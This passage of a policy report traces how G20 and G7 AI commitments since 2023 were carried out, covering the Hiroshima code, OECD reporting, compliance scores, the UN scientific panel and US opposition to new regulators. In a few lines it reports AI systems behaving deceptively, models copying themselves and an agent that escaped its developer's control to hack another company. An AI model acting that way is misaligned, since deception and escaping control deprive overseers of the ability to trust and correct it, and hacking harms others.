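These numbers measure interest better than results, because a government can sign a memorandum or receive advice and still have no working system. The research project DPI Map found that more than fifty governments had committed to building national DPI, but that it was hard to establish how many systems were running. According to the World Bank, fast payment systems that are also inclusive exist in just 8 percent of lower-middle-income countries, and in 16 percent of those in the upper-middle-income group.

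It is also unclear how much of this activity began with the declaration. The South Centre plausibly credits India's presidency with putting DPI on the global agenda. But UPI's growth within India is not evidence of the declaration's influence, because payments were already rising by 67 percent a year in August 2023, before the declaration, and the rate had slowed to 21 percent by November 2026.

The repository and the Alliance fared roughly as the leaders' wording on each would suggest, but the wording may not explain why their outcomes differed. India could build the repository's website on its own, whereas the Alliance depended on contributions from others.

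### AI for Africa

G20 leaders made the promise on AI and the SDGs more concrete in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative. Their declaration there describes it as a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. The leaders encouraged wider access in Africa to computing power, training, infrastructure and "high quality and representative datasets". They also supported "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", meaning AI that African countries control, and called for investment that creates lasting value on the continent.

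This is much more specific than the single line from New Delhi, because it identifies what African developers lack. But the leaders only "welcome" the initiative and "encourage" contributions to it, without naming donors, sums or dates. Elsewhere in the declaration, they noted that more than 600 million Africans have no electricity, which limits where anyone can install or use computing power. They also noted a new UNESCO facility to help countries write AI policies.

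### The AI Impact Summit of 2026

India returned to the development theme when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The summit's New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact had 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

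Seventeen of the G20's 21 members endorsed the text, including the United States and China. Argentina, Türkiye, South Africa and the African Union did not. South Africa's absence is surprising because it had launched AI for Africa only three months earlier. Twelve other African countries endorsed the text.

The participants described AI's promise as "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and called robust digital infrastructure a prerequisite for using it. Their main proposals were:

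- A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, to widen access to basic AI resources and support local innovation.
- A Global AI Impact Commons, to help countries copy and expand successful uses of AI.
- A Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices.
- An international network of scientific institutions that would pool their AI research capabilities.

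They also covered worker retraining and the energy efficiency of AI systems. Countries can contribute to the two commons and borrow from them as they like, as with the 2023 DPI repository.

The wording is as cautious as the G20's on the One Future Alliance. Participants "take note" of seven items, including the charter, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. They set no targets and promised no public money. Despite the summit's theme, they did not mention the SDGs or DPI by name.

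Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. One of the largest sums for poorer countries came from Microsoft, which announced that it was on track to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to them.

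## The promise of talks on international governance, and the G7's Hiroshima process

In paragraph 61, the G20 leaders promised "further discussions on international governance for AI" without naming a forum. Governments have since discussed the subject in several forums, mostly outside the G20. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, was among the quickest to produce a text. It published a code of conduct for AI developers seven weeks after the New Delhi summit.

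### Proposals after ChatGPT

Proposals for governing AI multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many borrowed the design of an existing international institution. German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Summit*, an analysis by an American think tank, mentions three models:

- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published research for governments but make no rules.
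- The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- The Financial Stability Board, which makes recommendations for the financial system. Supporters of this model called their version a Geotechnology Stability Board.

The three would place very different demands on governments. A government can ignore a scientific panel's findings, so it gives up little by joining one. Inspectors would need access to laboratories and data centres that companies and armed forces prefer to keep closed. A stability board would be more demanding than a panel but less demanding than inspections, since its members would face pressure to follow its recommendations but could refuse.

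At New Delhi, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted the G20 to go beyond its 2019 principles and called for a framework for "responsible human-centric AI governance". Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, supported the call. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a body like the IPCC to study AI's risks and benefits. US President Joe Biden stressed a commitment to developing and using AI responsibly.

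Only von der Leyen's proposal described an institution. She and Modi both spoke on 10 September, the day after the leaders adopted the declaration, so their proposals came too late to affect it.

The German Marshall Fund concluded that consensus on AI governance "proved elusive", because the leaders reaffirmed old principles, agreed to keep talking and made no further commitments. That is slightly too harsh, since the leaders also promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. But it is right about international governance, on which they agreed only to hold discussions.

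The Indian government was much more positive. Its junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called the declaration a "tremendous achievement", according to siliconindia's *G20 leaders Emphasize the importance of inclusive digital infrastructure*. He was talking about the whole declaration, and its hardest issue was the war in Ukraine, so India could have achieved a great deal at the summit without achieving much on AI.

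### The Hiroshima process, step by step

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. They asked their ministers to discuss generative AI and report by the end of the year, with help from the OECD. On 7 September, two days before the G20 adopted its declaration, the G7's digital ministers agreed to prepare guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. The G7 leaders endorsed both documents on 30 October.

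The principles and the code contain the same eleven points, which the code explains in more detail. They apply to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Among other things, developers should:

- Look for risks before releasing a system, partly through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
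- Watch for misuse and faults after release, and share information about incidents.
- Publish what the system can do, where it falls short and which uses are inappropriate.
- Protect the model against theft and other security threats.
- Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.

The G7 also listed specific dangers for developers to consider, including models that can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or copy themselves. The code is voluntary, and the G7 does not penalize developers that ignore it.

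Japan then looked for support outside the G7. In May 2024 Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, through which other countries back the principles and the code. Argentina and Australia, which belong to the G20 but not the G7, were among the countries that joined.

The G7 then asked the OECD to design a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code. The OECD launched it in February 2025 at an AI summit in France. According to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), organisations published 25 reports that year. The OECD released a simpler version in May 2026, partly to attract smaller firms and to cover AI agents, and received 31 more reports between June and September.

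The new questionnaire groups the code's eleven actions under seven themes, such as risk evaluation, information security and incident management. Several questions combine tick-boxes with space for a description. Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues explain that this lets readers count how many organisations report a practice and see how each carries it out.

The reports are useful, and a company that publishes a false answer risks its reputation. But participation is voluntary, and organisations write their own answers. The reports therefore do not cover developers that do not take part, and an organisation's statement that it does red-teaming does not show that the testing was good.

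The G7 is still working on advanced AI. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, and the chair issued a statement on the security of frontier AI. 春夏冬 (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, that the options included a high-level group of experts.

### Why the G7 could agree on more

The table compares the AI paragraph with the Hiroshima code. Both texts are non-binding, and it is a coincidence that each lists eleven items.

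| | G20 AI paragraph, September 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Seven countries and the EU |
| Whom it addresses | Mainly G20 governments | Organisations that develop advanced AI |
| Systems covered | AI in general | The most advanced systems, including generative AI |
| Detail | Eleven concerns, without explanation | Eleven actions, with examples |
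| Follow-up | None specified | Voluntary public reports since 2025 |

The G7's smaller membership is one reason for the difference. All seven countries belong to the OECD and had worked on its AI principles from the start. They were also broadly on the same side over the war in Ukraine, which had taken up much of the G20's negotiating time. At the G20, any wording also had to satisfy China and Russia, whose governments' views of free expression and state control are very different from the G7's.

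Addressing the code to developers probably mattered as well, because G7 governments could then support it without changing their laws. The EU was preparing binding rules at the time, while the United States was relying largely on voluntary promises from companies, but both could endorse the same list of good practices. The United States was also home to most of the leading developers, so the G7 already included the government best placed to influence them.

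The G7's members, counting the European Union, make up eight of the G20's 21 members. They already planned to produce a more detailed text on AI through the G7, so they may have had little reason to push for one in New Delhi. No public record of the negotiations confirms this.

The G7 had advantages, but China had no part in writing its code, even though Chinese companies were among the most important developers outside the United States. A code that only Western developers follow would do little about a dangerous Chinese model, and China's absence has become more serious. In September 2026, Geo News carried a Reuters report that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were gaining ground on American systems.

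India and Brazil were absent for a different reason. They are large developing countries, and the G7 is a group of rich ones. Their priorities include access to computing power, data and skills, as well as safety. The code encourages developers to work on global problems such as health and climate change, but it does not require anyone to share resources. Countries outside the G7 could support the text through the Friends Group, but only after the G7 had written it.

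The G7's document was therefore more useful, although the G20 had the more representative membership. In principle the G20 could have adopted the G7's document, as it had adopted the OECD's principles in 2019. But those principles were broad values, and getting 21 members to accept a list of specific tests and security measures would have been harder.

### How every member got full marks

The G20 Research Group's test for the promise of talks requires a member to promote international cooperation on AI and to further discussions on its international governance. A member scores +1 for doing both, 0 for only promoting cooperation and −1 for doing neither.

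By 19 May 2024, 18 of the 20 members rated had scored +1 and the other two, Argentina and Mexico, had scored 0, for an average of +0.90 (Raina and Batra, 2024, *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report*). By October 2024, all 20 had scored +1. The group did not rate the African Union, which had only just joined.

The group also publishes its scores as percentages, with −1 as 0 percent and +1 as 100 percent. The interim average of +0.90 is therefore 95 percent. If every member had complied only partly, the G20 would get 50 percent, which sounds better than an average score of 0.

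Argentina's case illustrates what counted. In the interim report, the analyst listed three actions:

- A seminar in September 2023 on web accessibility and AI, which Argentina organised with a regional telecommunications body. Speakers discussed AI's benefits for disabled people and the need to agree on regulation.
- A regional conference in October 2023 on AI and "digital sovereignty", which included guidelines for regulating AI in South America.
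- A UN General Assembly resolution in March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI for development, which UN members adopted by consensus.

The analyst counted the UN resolution as strong action on cooperation but found no strong action on governance. This is a little surprising, because the October conference covered regional regulation and the group's guidelines allow for any action aimed at developing or assessing international rules.

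In the final report, Raina and Batra added several actions by Argentina. It had joined the Hiroshima Friends Group on 2 May 2024 and taken part in work on the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty that the organisation adopted on 17 May. Argentina's parliament had co-hosted a regional meeting on AI in June. The country had also joined a second UN consensus resolution in July and statements by G20 ministers. These additions raised its score to +1.

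The Friends Group and the convention both came before the interim cut-off of 19 May, but the interim entry on Argentina did not include them. Part of Argentina's rise from 0 to +1 therefore reflects a fuller list of evidence rather than a change in its behaviour after May.

The test was also easier to pass than its two parts suggest, because the guidelines treat work on governance as a type of cooperation, so one action on governance can satisfy both parts. The action does not have to be new, and "verbal reference affirmation" can count towards cooperation. After the UN adopted its resolution by consensus in March 2024, scoring −1 became almost impossible for a G20 country, because each could get credit for joining the consensus.

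A perfect score therefore shows that every rated member took part in some international discussion of AI governance, whether by organising a major negotiation or by attending a conference. It does not show that the New Delhi declaration caused them to take part. The G7 had launched the Hiroshima process before the New Delhi summit, and the British government had already announced the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, which Raina and Batra counted towards the scores of Australia and Brazil.

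The fault lies mostly with the promise, because the leaders undertook only to promote discussions, and members did promote or join them. Requiring a treaty or a new institution would have meant scoring a commitment that nobody made. The German Marshall Fund's verdict and the Research Group's perfect score are both reasonable, because the fund looked for agreement on governance and the group looked for participation in talks.

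### The UN panel and dialogue

The closest match to von der Leyen's proposal came from the United Nations. In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

Developing countries had taken an early interest in the idea of a scientific panel. One week after the New Delhi summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, welcomed the idea but insisted that the panel include experts from the developing world, as Raina and Batra recount. A UN body was better suited than the G7 to including them, and it also gave a voice to the many countries outside the G20.

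The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. The panel said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

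Its two chairs warned bluntly of the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, pointed to growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively. He said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, warned that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits.

The UN scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes it as a meeting of governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups on how to regulate AI.

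The panel and the dialogue fit the G20's promise well, since the panel supplies evidence and the dialogue is a discussion. But it is hard to say how much the promise contributed to either. G20 countries supported the UN's AI resolutions in 2024, but so did the rest of the General Assembly, and von der Leyen had suggested a panel independently of the declaration's text.

### From a task force to "national sovereignty"

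The G20 continued its own talks. In September 2024, under Brazil's presidency, its digital ministers reaffirmed their support for international dialogue. South Africa then created a task force on AI, which met in Cape Town on 30 September 2025.

The result was a chair's statement, which does not require every member to approve each word. In the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), South Africa called for "meaningful participation of all nations" in shaping AI. It also stressed global governance in which developing countries could take part, and cited the UN's resolutions and the Global Digital Compact. However, the meeting affirmed each jurisdiction's right to develop and regulate AI in accordance with international law.

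The task force encouraged members to contribute to the international debate and identify the best responses to risks, but it did not propose a G20 institution for governing AI. The G20 held more discussions over the next two years, and the main recommendation on governance to come from them was further discussion.

The United States was less receptive to international governance of AI when it assumed the G20 presidency. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill in September 2026, its officials opposed new bodies to oversee AI. They also warned against an "FDA for AI", according to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026). The FDA must approve medicines before companies can sell them in the United States, and officials argued that a similar system for AI would delay products and undermine innovation.

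Stan argues that the American position was effective because it concerned procedure. If the United States could prevent governments from creating a body to write rules, it did not have to defeat each proposed rule. Stan also notes that the United States had made a similar case at the 2025 Paris AI summit, where it declined to sign the international statement.

New bodies can duplicate existing ones, and a single global regulator could spread its mistakes everywhere, so there is a reasonable argument against creating them. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, the Financial Stability Board's chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. One could take this as evidence that existing institutions can deal with AI in their own fields.

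But the Board covers only finance, and some dangers, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control, are not confined to one sector. According to Geo News, a rogue OpenAI agent recently hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. An international body could investigate such incidents or set common testing standards without approving every product, so the objection to an "FDA for AI" does not rule out all the alternatives.

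Canada's government took a different position before the meeting, saying its delegation would ask countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety". That phrase does not appear in the ministers' statement.

In 2023 the G20 leaders promised to promote international discussions, but in 2026 the ministers only allowed for them, qualifying their call for national sovereignty with the words "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The ministers did not rule out new regulators, and their statement still supports international cooperation on some practical matters, including AI in public services and the science of measuring AI.

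*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the US administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI while its own officials were still divided.

The G20 leaders could take up the subject again at the Miami summit in December 2026. One of the themes in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), produced with the G20 Research Group, is "super intelligence" that benefits everyone. On 4 December, ten days before the summit, members still disagreed on some sections of the draft declaration, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).
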